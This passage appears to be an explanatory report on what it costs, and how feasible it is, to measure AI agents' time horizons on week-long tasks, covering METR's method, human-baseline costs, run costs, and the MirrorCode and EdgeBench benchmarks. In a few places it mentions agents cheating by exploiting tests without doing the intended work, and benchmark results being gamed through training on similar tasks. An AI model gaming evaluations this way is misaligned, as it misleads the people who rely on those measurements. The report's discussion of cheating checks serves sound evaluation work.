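# The cost and feasibility of evaluating AI agents on week-long tasks

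## What a week-long task is and how agents are scored on one

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps to carry out a task. Companies, nonprofits and governments test agents to find out how much work they can finish without help. Their interest is partly commercial and partly about risk, since an agent that could do weeks of AI research on its own might speed up AI development. The usual tests use tasks that take a skilled person minutes or hours, and these are now too easy for the best agents. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A week-long task is one that takes a skilled person about 40 working hours, however long the agent spends on it.

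The model runs inside software called a scaffold, which gives it tools and manages its steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes two scaffolds from METR, the nonprofit whose tests dominate this field. In the simpler one, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a usage limit. In the other, Triframe, the model proposes six commands and scores each twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the best average score. A test result therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, two older models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse on the same tasks.

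Most agent tests use verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and reliably. One example is rewriting a trading simulation to produce the same results 30 times faster. Other tasks are hard to check with a program. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein gives the example of writing a good short story. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and takes a long time to show.

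### Human time, running time and steps

People use a task's "length" to mean human working time, the agent's running time by the clock, or the number of steps the agent takes. Evaluators establish human working time with a human baseline, which is a timed attempt at the task by a qualified person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. In late 2025 Rein estimated that agents take roughly 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, with a good deal of reasoning before each one.

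METR measures tasks by how long they take a human. Rein sees the number of actions a task inherently requires as an attractive alternative, but METR's attempts to make that measurable have yielded little. Human time also seems easy to interpret, though it depends heavily on which person does the task.

Kwa and colleagues use the word "context" for what experienced employees know about a task that is neither in the instructions nor common knowledge among outside experts. They gave contractors a few real software issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A week-long task in this literature is one that would take a newcomer a week, or about 40 hours. If the same ratio held for tasks that long, an insider would need between two hours and one working day. The ratio probably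 shrinks as tasks get longer, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once, and the comparison rests on four issues that a maintainer could fix in 20 minutes or less. Still, the agents' success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which a fitted curve puts the agent's chance of success at a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. Measuring it takes four steps.

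First, people attempt the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these baselines, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long (the ordinary average would be 5). METR excludes failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, such as boredom or unfamiliarity with one tool, and that its pay scheme gave them some incentive to quit early. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises agents' horizons by 28 to 47%, though it hardly changes how fast horizons grow.

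Second, the agent attempts each task several times (eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure), and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the passing threshold at human level. An agent that completes most of an eight-hour task usually scores zero.

Third, the evaluator fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The formula is:

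p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. Kwa and colleagues write this equation as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives less weight to tasks with many near-duplicates in the suite.

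The fourth step is to read off the horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 for any steepness β, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The following data are invented. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human time for the task | Passes out of 100 (invented) | Chance from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80 | 80% |
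| 4 hours | 50 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20 | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6 | 6% |

The best fit is h = 4 hours and β = 1. The 50% horizon is therefore 4 hours, and the 80% horizon is 4 × 1/4 = 1 hour. On a 40-hour task, the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 40/4), or about 9%. A successor to this agent would need a 50% horizon of 40 hours to pass half of week-long tasks, and 160 hours to pass 80% of them at the same steepness. The fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

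Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures can lengthen the estimated 50% horizon. A logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve flattens to accommodate them and reaches 50% at a longer task length. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced every result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This improved the agent's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

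METR also assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This is mildly reassuring for week-long tasks, because the flat stretch is among short tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks longer than those in the data.

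### What counts as one task

METR's tasks are coherent, self-contained units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It therefore counts a set of a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A search through ten million words of text doesn't qualify as a long task either, because a thousand people could each take a share and finish in a morning. METR's model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

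Arithmetic supports the rule. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of solving each one-hour problem, independently of the others, and an evaluator combines a thousand of these problems into a "thousand-hour task". If the evaluator scores the share of problems solved, the agent's expected score is 99%. If the evaluator requires all thousand to be right, the agent's chance of passing is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Neither figure shows whether the agent can keep a long piece of work coherent, because no part of the test required it to.

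The rule makes week-long tasks hard to find. Much of an ordinary working week consists of separate jobs of an hour or two, and a week of such jobs does not qualify. An evaluator has to find or invent 40 hours of work in which later parts depend on earlier ones and a program can still check the result.

### How the first suites ran out

Kwa, West and colleagues published the original version of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, in March 2025. It used 170 tasks. Most ranged from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds) to speeding up the trading simulation (8 hours), and a few were longer. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

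In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated how long the other 26 take. Such estimates are rough, and METR found that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length. On the new suite, agents' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

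The larger suite was useful for only a few months. By February, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated, meaning that agents did almost too well on it for it to measure their limit. As a suite saturates, the time horizon estimate becomes uncertain before any agent gets a perfect score. If an agent passes nearly everything up to the longest task, there are few failures to show where its success curve drops through 50%, and a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate dropped to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering problems.

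On May 8, 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. A week-long task takes 40 hours, two and a half times that limit, and no task in the suite exceeds 30 hours. If an agent's horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow from 16 hours to 40 in about six months. METR responded with a suite of far longer tasks, which it used in November 2026 for the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

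### What a horizon does not mean

One of the lead researchers on the original study, in a January note for METR (2026), defines an AI's horizon as the amount of serial human labor it can replace with a 50% success rate. A 40-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a person 40 hours, not to how long the agent can run unattended. The agent might need an afternoon for it. The 50% success rate also doesn't apply to every task individually. GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over 2 hours, always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

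A horizon also does not show that an agent can do the job of someone who knows the project. METR compares agents with a new hire or freelancer who has little or no prior context. Its tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. The original suite contains no task in which the agent works with a person over several exchanges, so it does not measure how an agent would do with a manager's weekly feedback. Evidence from real workplaces suggests the gap is large. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

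A horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't carry over to another. According to the January note, horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through ordinary programs, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's suite is far too small to measure horizons at that success rate.

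### What an evaluator has to pay for

Applying this method to week-long tasks means paying for four things. Someone has to build the task, including its instructions, its working environment and the program that scores it. Qualified people, ideally several, have to attempt it while being timed, and at this length many will fail or give up. The agent has to run several times for every new model. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model could in principle take a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair. Finally, someone has to check the results for cheating, which means passing by exploiting the test without doing the intended work. METR flags suspect runs with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review them.

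Few evaluators can afford all four for enough week-long tasks, and the alternatives reduce the expense in different ways. Some evaluators keep automatic scoring but use only a few tasks. Others give partial credit for the stages an agent completes, or build long tasks from shorter ones. Experts can judge open-ended projects that no program could score. Researchers can also study deployment logs, which record what agents did in real use, or run uplift trials, which measure how having an AI system changes what people achieve or how fast they achieve it. Logs and uplift trials may cover work far closer to a real job than any test suite does, but neither yields a time horizon directly.

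## What it costs to build, time and run long tasks

An evaluator pays some of the cost of a test suite once for each task, and the rest again for every new model:

Total cost = tasks × (building + attempts × hours × hourly pay) + models × tasks × runs × computing cost per run + review of the results

Here "attempts" is the number of people timed on each task, "hours" is how long each of them works, and "runs" is the number of times an agent tries each task.

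The hours a person spends on each attempt grow in direct proportion to task length. The number of attempts needed grows too, because people fail long tasks more often. Kwa and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the attempts at the longer tasks in their suite succeeded. Building costs probably grow more slowly. A week-long task needs one set of instructions, one working environment and one scoring program, as a short task does, but someone also has to finish it at least once to show that it is possible. The computing cost and review time for each run rise with the number of steps the agent takes. The number of tasks, models and runs does not depend on task length, though an evaluator with a fixed budget will have to use fewer tasks if they are longer.

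### Paying people to work for a week

In November 2026 METR was offering $200 to $350 an hour for timed attempts at its tasks. If half of all attempts fail, an evaluator that wants three successful attempts at each 40-hour task needs six attempts on average. If the people who fail also work the full 40 hours, then at the midpoint rate of $275 an hour the six attempts cost 6 × 40 × $275 = $66,000 per task, or about $2 million for 30 tasks. A one-hour task would cost $1,650 under the same assumptions. The 40-hour task would cost $48,000 at the bottom of METR's pay range and $84,000 at the top.

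The assumption that half of attempts fail has some support. The original time horizon study drew nearly all its tasks longer than a minute from two suites, HCAST (varied software tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research problems). People made 558 timed attempts at these tasks, and 286 (51%) succeeded. But most of the tasks were far shorter than 40 hours. If only a quarter of attempts at a week-long task succeed, the evaluator needs 12 attempts and the price doubles to $132,000. If people who fail give up halfway through on average, the original estimate of $66,000 falls to $49,500. Even with a 50% success rate, about one task in 18 would by chance need more than ten attempts to reach three successes.

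Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people, using the same method as for the agents, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to 8 hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low, partly because the pay scheme, which included bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times, encouraged some people to quit early. A pay scheme for week-long tasks would have to make it worthwhile to continue after a bad day.

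Long tasks are also harder to supervise. METR recorded people's screens and audio so that staff could check for cheating, and it threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Doing the same for the example suite would produce 7,200 hours of recordings, and participants would have a strong incentive to ask an AI model for help.

At 240 hours per task, the total hours of human work in the original study would be enough to time only about ten week-long tasks. METR has formal baselines for only three of the newer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

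Evaluators can reduce the waste by fixing the time and measuring the score. In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best result they could, and the passing threshold was the average score of those who worked between seven and nine hours. No attempt counts as a failure under this design, so three 40-hour attempts would cost $33,000 instead of $66,000. The design only works for tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run as fast as possible. It also defines a task's length by the time limit the evaluator chose, such as 40 hours.

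### Finding the hours in the calendar

People who can do this work usually have jobs. An expert who can spare ten hours a week needs four weeks for one attempt at a 40-hour task. The evaluator can start six people on a task at once and perhaps pay for more successes than it needs. It can also start three and replace those who fail, but replacing them adds at least another four weeks.

The example suite of 30 tasks needs six attempts per task, or 180 in total, which take 7,200 hours. Twenty experts working ten hours a week would need 36 weeks, during which agents' time horizons would nearly quadruple at the rate METR measured in January. Working full-time, they would need nine weeks. Nobody can attempt the same task twice, so each task needs at least six qualified people, who are hard to find in narrow specialties.

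Part-time work may distort the measured times, because a task that takes 40 hours when done in one week may take a different number of hours when spread over a month. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port. Someone who returns to a project after six days away will probably spend more time on this.

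### Running and reviewing each new model

The second part of the equation covers work that METR repeats for each model. METR begins by getting access and learning how the model behaves. An unreleased model needs access controls, and its interface may have new quirks to debug. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and host, METR has to find a provider that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because the test tasks are private. Staff then try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

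The roughly 1,000 main runs begin only then. Afterwards, staff review the runs for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure and price a model's input and output). The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't have the capacity to do it for every release. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon.

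*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on computing costs. The team made 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 existing benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. They cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading the runs over hundreds of virtual machines.

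The $40,000 leaves out a lot of labor. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week before the team built shared software for it, and that software was a large engineering project. A change to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds. The team had already spent a significant amount on runs with one scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark when they found, through an automated review of the logs, that it had a data leak that invalidated its results. Because they used existing benchmarks, they paid nothing to build tasks or time people on them.

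The price of a run also depends heavily on the model. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More expensive models did not always do better. On one science benchmark, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Evaluators who want to find the limit of what agents can do will usually have to pay for the expensive runs anyway.

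For long tasks, the cost of a run can grow faster than the number of steps. At each step, a simple scaffold sends the model everything that has happened so far. If every step adds k tokens, n steps require k × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, 50 steps require 2.6 million input tokens and 500 steps require 250 million, so ten times as many steps cost almost a hundred times as much. In practice, companies charge less for text the model has already processed, and scaffolds summarize or drop old material, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps but more slowly than this formula implies.

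Running tasks in parallel shortens the wait for a thousand runs, but not for one long run. Long runs are also more likely to break down. If the infrastructure has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, a one-hour run has a 99% chance of finishing and a ten-hour run about 90%. A ten-hour run that fails in its ninth hour has already used most of its budget.

Reviewing takes skilled people too. When METR graded fixes to its own code by hand, the code's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per submission and contractors took 8. The maintainers also graded more consistently, with correlations between graders of 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. These fixes were small, and a week's worth of code would take far longer to read. Cheaper reviewers might not save money if their grades differ this much.

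The table below puts the whole equation together for two suites of 30 tasks. The timing costs come from the example above. The other assumptions are invented, and readers with better numbers should replace them:

- Building a task takes 40 hours of work plus one complete solution, at $275 an hour.
- A run costs $2 for a one-hour task, close to the leaderboard's average, and 40 times as much for a week-long one.
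- Two reviewers, also at $275 an hour, each read one run in five. This takes 15 minutes per run for the short tasks and two hours for the long ones.

| Expense | 30 one-hour tasks | 30 forty-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Building (once) | $338,000 | $660,000 |
| Timing people (once) | $50,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Computing, six runs per task (each model) | $360 | $14,400 |
| Review (each model) | $5,000 | $39,600 |
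| Total after ten models | $441,000 | $3,180,000 |

The long suite costs about seven times as much as the short one. Timing people makes up 11% of the total for the short tasks and 62% for the long ones. With ten models, computing would cost as much as timing people only if each run cost about $1,100. That is possible for an agent that works for days on an expensive model, but on these assumptions the human baselines are the first place to look for savings.

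### Cheaper ways to time a task

The simplest substitute for a timed attempt is to ask an expert how long the task would take. METR does this when it has no successful attempt, because nobody tried the task or everyone who tried it failed. These estimates are not much less accurate than the time from a single successful attempt. METR reckoned in its March note that 80% of individual successful attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, compared with a factor of 4 for estimates. A single attempt is imprecise because people work at very different speeds.

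METR's model treats these errors as independent, so the spread, measured on a logarithmic scale, is divided by the square root of the number of successful attempts. The prices are for a 40-hour task on the same terms as the example.

| Basis for the task's length | 80% of values fall within a factor of | Expected price |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | 3.8 | A few hundred dollars |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 | $22,000 |
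| Three successful attempts | 1.8 | $66,000 |
| Six successful attempts | 1.5 | $132,000 |

Paying $22,000 for one successful timed run is hard to justify if an expert can estimate how long the task takes nearly as accurately in an hour. But the estimates are probably less accurate than this comparison suggests, because METR could only check them on tasks that someone had finished. The tasks with only an estimate include those that nobody could finish.

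Estimates can also be wrong in a consistent direction, which does more damage than random error. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software. Its annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. These estimates were too short compared with the times METR's contractors took, especially for the easiest issues. This lowered the measured horizons of weaker, older models and so probably made progress look faster. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

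The more likely problem with week-long tasks is that their lengths are overestimated. An evaluator who estimates the lengths of many tasks and then picks the longest will tend to pick tasks whose estimates were too high. For example, suppose the true lengths in a pool of tasks have a median of 2 hours and a wide spread (a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm), and an expert with METR's typical error estimates that one of them takes 40 hours. The best guess for that task's true length is about 15 hours. The correction would be much smaller if the evaluator had set out to build week-long tasks, since the pool would then center on 40 hours.

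METR thinks the estimated lengths of most of the longest tasks in its January suite are probably too high, and it tried two ways of measuring how this affects models' horizons. Capping every task at 8 hours reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to lengths with no error. This suggested that correcting for the error would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

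A second substitute is the time a person takes to work through a task during quality checks, which evaluators run to find errors before using the task. Recording this time adds no cost. Kwa and colleagues used such times to inform their estimates but did not count them as baselines, because the attempts did not follow strict timing conditions and the people were often METR's own staff. The recorded time may be too short if the tester knows the intended solution, or too long if they stop to repair the task, so the direction of the error can differ between tasks.

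For tasks taken from real work, evaluators can also use project records to estimate how long a person would take. A company may know that a feature took one engineer six days, but that engineer already knew the project, and a newcomer might take several times as long. The recorded time also tends to include meetings, interruptions and waiting for other people. An evaluator could adjust for both problems, but only by timing some newcomers, which is the expense it was using the records to avoid.

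METR has accepted the errors of estimation for its newer suite, whose human times, according to Faisal, are mostly estimates.

### How much the timing errors matter

METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler dropped this assumption and carried the uncertainty about human times through to the time horizons and their trend. The uncertainty came from failed attempts, tasks with only a few successes, and tasks with no successes, for which METR had used an estimate.

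The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The confidence intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, a modest increase given that the choice of tasks already makes them very wide. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An agent with a measured horizon of 40 hours might then have a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours.

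It makes sense that errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. The fitted curve depends on t/h, the ratio of the task's length to the agent's horizon, so if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well. The ratio between an older model's horizon and a newer one's is unchanged, and the doubling time depends only on that ratio.

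The argument fails if the error changes with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be checked with the public data. Suppose typical professionals attempted the one-hour tasks, and people twice as fast attempted the 40-hour tasks. Measured growth in the horizon from 1 hour to 40 would then be growth from 1 hour to 80, about one more doubling, and the true doubling time would be 16% shorter than the measured one. Overestimating how long the longest tasks take would instead make the measured doubling time too short. An evaluator who times people on short tasks but estimates the times for long ones could easily introduce this kind of error.

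How much accurate timing matters depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know how fast horizons are growing can use rough human times, as long as they are equally rough at every task length. A regulator or company with a rule that applies once agents can do a week's work needs to know the horizon itself, and a difference of a factor of 2.3 would determine whether the rule applies. Even perfect timing would leave some uncertainty, because human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots that show how well human time matches difficulty for AI, especially as suites add longer tasks.

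### How many tasks and runs are enough

METR's March note names task selection as a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. There are too few tasks with lengths near the best agents' horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when those horizons were between one and four hours, METR's data included only 14 tasks in that range. With 14 tasks, passing or failing one more changes the success rate by 7 percentage points. The task topics were also public, so a company could have trained its model on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

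More runs of the same tasks do little to help. Repeating a run gives new information only about tasks on which the agent's results are mixed, and for GPT-5 these were only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If the mixed third are coin flips, and the rest are split evenly between certain passes and certain failures, the margin of error on the agent's average success rate works out as follows:

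| Tasks near the agent's horizon | Runs of each | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | ±26 |
| 14 | 6 | ±22 |
| 14 | 60 | ±21 |
| 30 | 6 | ±15 |
| 56 | 6 | ±11 |

Raising the number of runs per task from 6 to 60 narrows the margin of error by one point, while quadrupling the number of tasks halves it. METR's six runs per task are therefore about as many as are worth paying for, at least for this purpose.

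The row with 30 tasks matches the suite in the cost example. Suppose an agent passes half of its runs on those 40-hour tasks, so its measured horizon is 40 hours. With a margin of 15 points, its true success rate could be between 35% and 65%. On a success curve with a steepness of 1, as in the earlier invented example, that range corresponds to a horizon of about 22 to 74 hours. After spending about $2 million on timing, the evaluator knows the horizon only to within a factor of two in each direction, which is also the typical width of METR's intervals.

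Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, the doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes this to the new tasks having a slightly different distribution of difficulty. This 18% drop is larger than any change from the reanalysis of human times. Forecasts also depend on the model used. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of progress to METR's results and finds that they explain past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

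This favors spending money on more tasks over timing each one carefully. On the assumptions above, a week-long task costs $22,000 to build, or $88,000 to build and time. A budget of $2.64 million would pay for either 30 tasks with three successful baselines each or 120 tasks with estimated times. Random errors in the estimates would largely average out over 120 tasks, but a shared bias would not. A sensible compromise would be to build about 100 tasks and time people on six of them, to check whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

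METR's three formal baselines could serve the same purpose for its newer suite, but three tasks are a weak check. If the errors were as large as those METR found in its earlier estimates, the average bias would remain uncertain by more than a factor of two, even with three successes on each task.

High reliability is far more expensive to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, an evaluator needs about 300 different tasks with no failures. That is because an agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row (0.99 to the power of 300). If the agent fails even once, the evaluator needs more tasks. At $66,000 each, timing people on 300 week-long tasks would cost about $20 million.

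Estimating a 99% horizon from the fitted curve avoids the expense, but the result depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. In the earlier invented example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has a 99% horizon of 4 hours divided by 99, or about 2.4 minutes. An agent would need a 50% horizon of 3,960 hours, roughly two years of full-time work, for the same curve to give it a 99% chance on a 40-hour task. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit high success rates separately from the rest. METR acknowledges in its January note that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks it usually fails.

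METR does not report 99% horizons. It explains in its guide to the measurements that current agents would have to be tested on very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on, and that the results would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks in a suite have faulty instructions or a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent passes only 98% of them, so the suite cannot show a 99% success rate at any length. To check a week-long task for such faults, an evaluator has to work through a week of material, and a fault that makes the task impossible may not appear until the last day.

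## Long tasks that a computer can score

A task with a ready-made check spares the evaluator some of this work. The evaluator can ask an agent to rebuild an existing program and compare the two programs' outputs, or set a speed to beat and time the result. In July 2026, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, to illustrate a new measure of how well agents optimize. An evaluator can also hold back part of a dataset and score the agent's predictions on that part.

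An existing program is especially useful because it supplies the right answer for any input, so the evaluator can generate tests by running it. It also shows that the task is possible. In the cost example above, each week-long task took 40 hours to set up and another 40 for someone to solve once, for a total of $22,000. An existing solution removes about half of that cost.

The savings on scoring are larger. Suppose an expert charges $275 an hour and needs two hours to grade a week's worth of code. Grading six runs from each of ten models would cost $33,000 per task, while a test program does the same grading for almost nothing. The evaluator still has to find out how long the task takes a person, and someone still has to check for cheating.

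### METR's longer suite

The longest task in the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 takes a person about 200 hours, compared with 30 hours in the January suite. METR needed longer tasks to narrow its estimates for the best agents. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that after the January expansion added longer tasks, the upper bound on the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

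According to the account Faisal relays, the horizons of the leading agents are now about a working week and double roughly every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. They would grow about 50-fold if the doubling time were 2.1 months, and five- to sixfold if it were 4.9. The interval includes the doubling time METR reported in January for the period since 2023 (131 days, or 4.3 months), so the new estimate doesn't establish that progress has sped up.

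Errors in human times could distort both this trend and the 40-hour figure, because METR has timed people on many short tasks but mostly estimated times for long ones. Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents did worse on costlier tasks than on others of the same length, so a suite with few costly tasks would give longer horizons.

The January suite became unreliable at about half the length of its longest task. If the same proportion holds for the new suite, it will become unreliable at a horizon of around 107 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach that point in about five months at the current rate. This is only a rough guide, since reliability also depends on how many tasks are near the agent's limit.

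### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

METR also paid for a benchmark made up entirely of large jobs with a ready-made check. Rein (2026) announced the first results in *MirrorCode* in April. The agent has to write a program that produces exactly the same output as an existing one. It can run the original from the command line, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters and cryptography tools. Some tests stay hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by writing a lookup table of known answers.

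One of the targets is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing only one on a rarely used command for editing dates. The agent failed under a strict pass mark, though Epoch AI reasonably treats the result as near-perfect.

The benchmark's developers believe an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 hours) for gotree. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 5.8 weeks, and the range extends a factor of 2.9 on either side. METR's own expert estimates are less precise than that, so the range may be too narrow. Even so, an engineer would have to be twice as fast as the developers' lowest figure to finish gotree in a 40-hour week.

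Paying one person at METR's midpoint rate to rebuild gotree would cost between $22,000 and $187,000, and the attempt might fail, so it is understandable that an evaluator would settle for an estimate. The result shows that an agent can finish at least one task longer than a week, but because the estimate is so uncertain, it gives little indication of whether the agent's limit is nearer to two weeks or four months.

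MirrorCode also allows far more spending on each run than most evaluations do. Many software benchmarks stop an agent after $1 to $10 of computing, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. A failure under such a limit may only show that the money ran out. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help. That is more than the $1,100 at which computing cost as much as timing people in the example above.

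Runs this long need infrastructure that can save their state and resume them. At the 1% hourly failure rate used earlier, only about one 19-day run in a hundred would finish uninterrupted. Epoch AI now uses a more limited setup for its public leaderboard: 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, with three runs per task. Each run is limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so a 19-day run would end 12 days early.

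When the full benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the developers as saying that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. MirrorCode was therefore still hard enough to distinguish between models. These scores can't be compared with those on the current leaderboard, which uses different programs, languages and budgets.

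The benchmark has fewer independent tasks than its task count suggests. Epoch AI has released 22 of the programs in six programming languages, which gives 132 tasks, but an agent that has worked out how to rebuild a program in one language will probably do well on the same program in another. On the assumptions used earlier for METR's tasks, the leaderboard's 30 tasks would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points if they were independent. If agents always succeeded in both of a program's two languages or failed in both, the 30 tasks would be equivalent to 15, and the margin would exceed 21 points.

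Agents may also remember the answers. The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did. If memory explained the results, we would expect the reverse. This is good evidence that agents are doing more than reciting code, but Epoch AI can't rule out that memory helps. Three private programs provide a partial check, but they are too few to measure the size of the effect.

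A more basic limitation is that the agent never has to decide what to build. The original program fully defines what the new one should do, and the agent can consult it without limit, whereas an engineer building a new product has no such reference.

### Long runs without a finish line

Pass/fail scoring loses information on tasks where there is always room to improve. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, instead tracks how an agent's score rises as it works. Its developers chose 134 tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum score.

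| Kind of task | Number | What tells the agent how it is doing |
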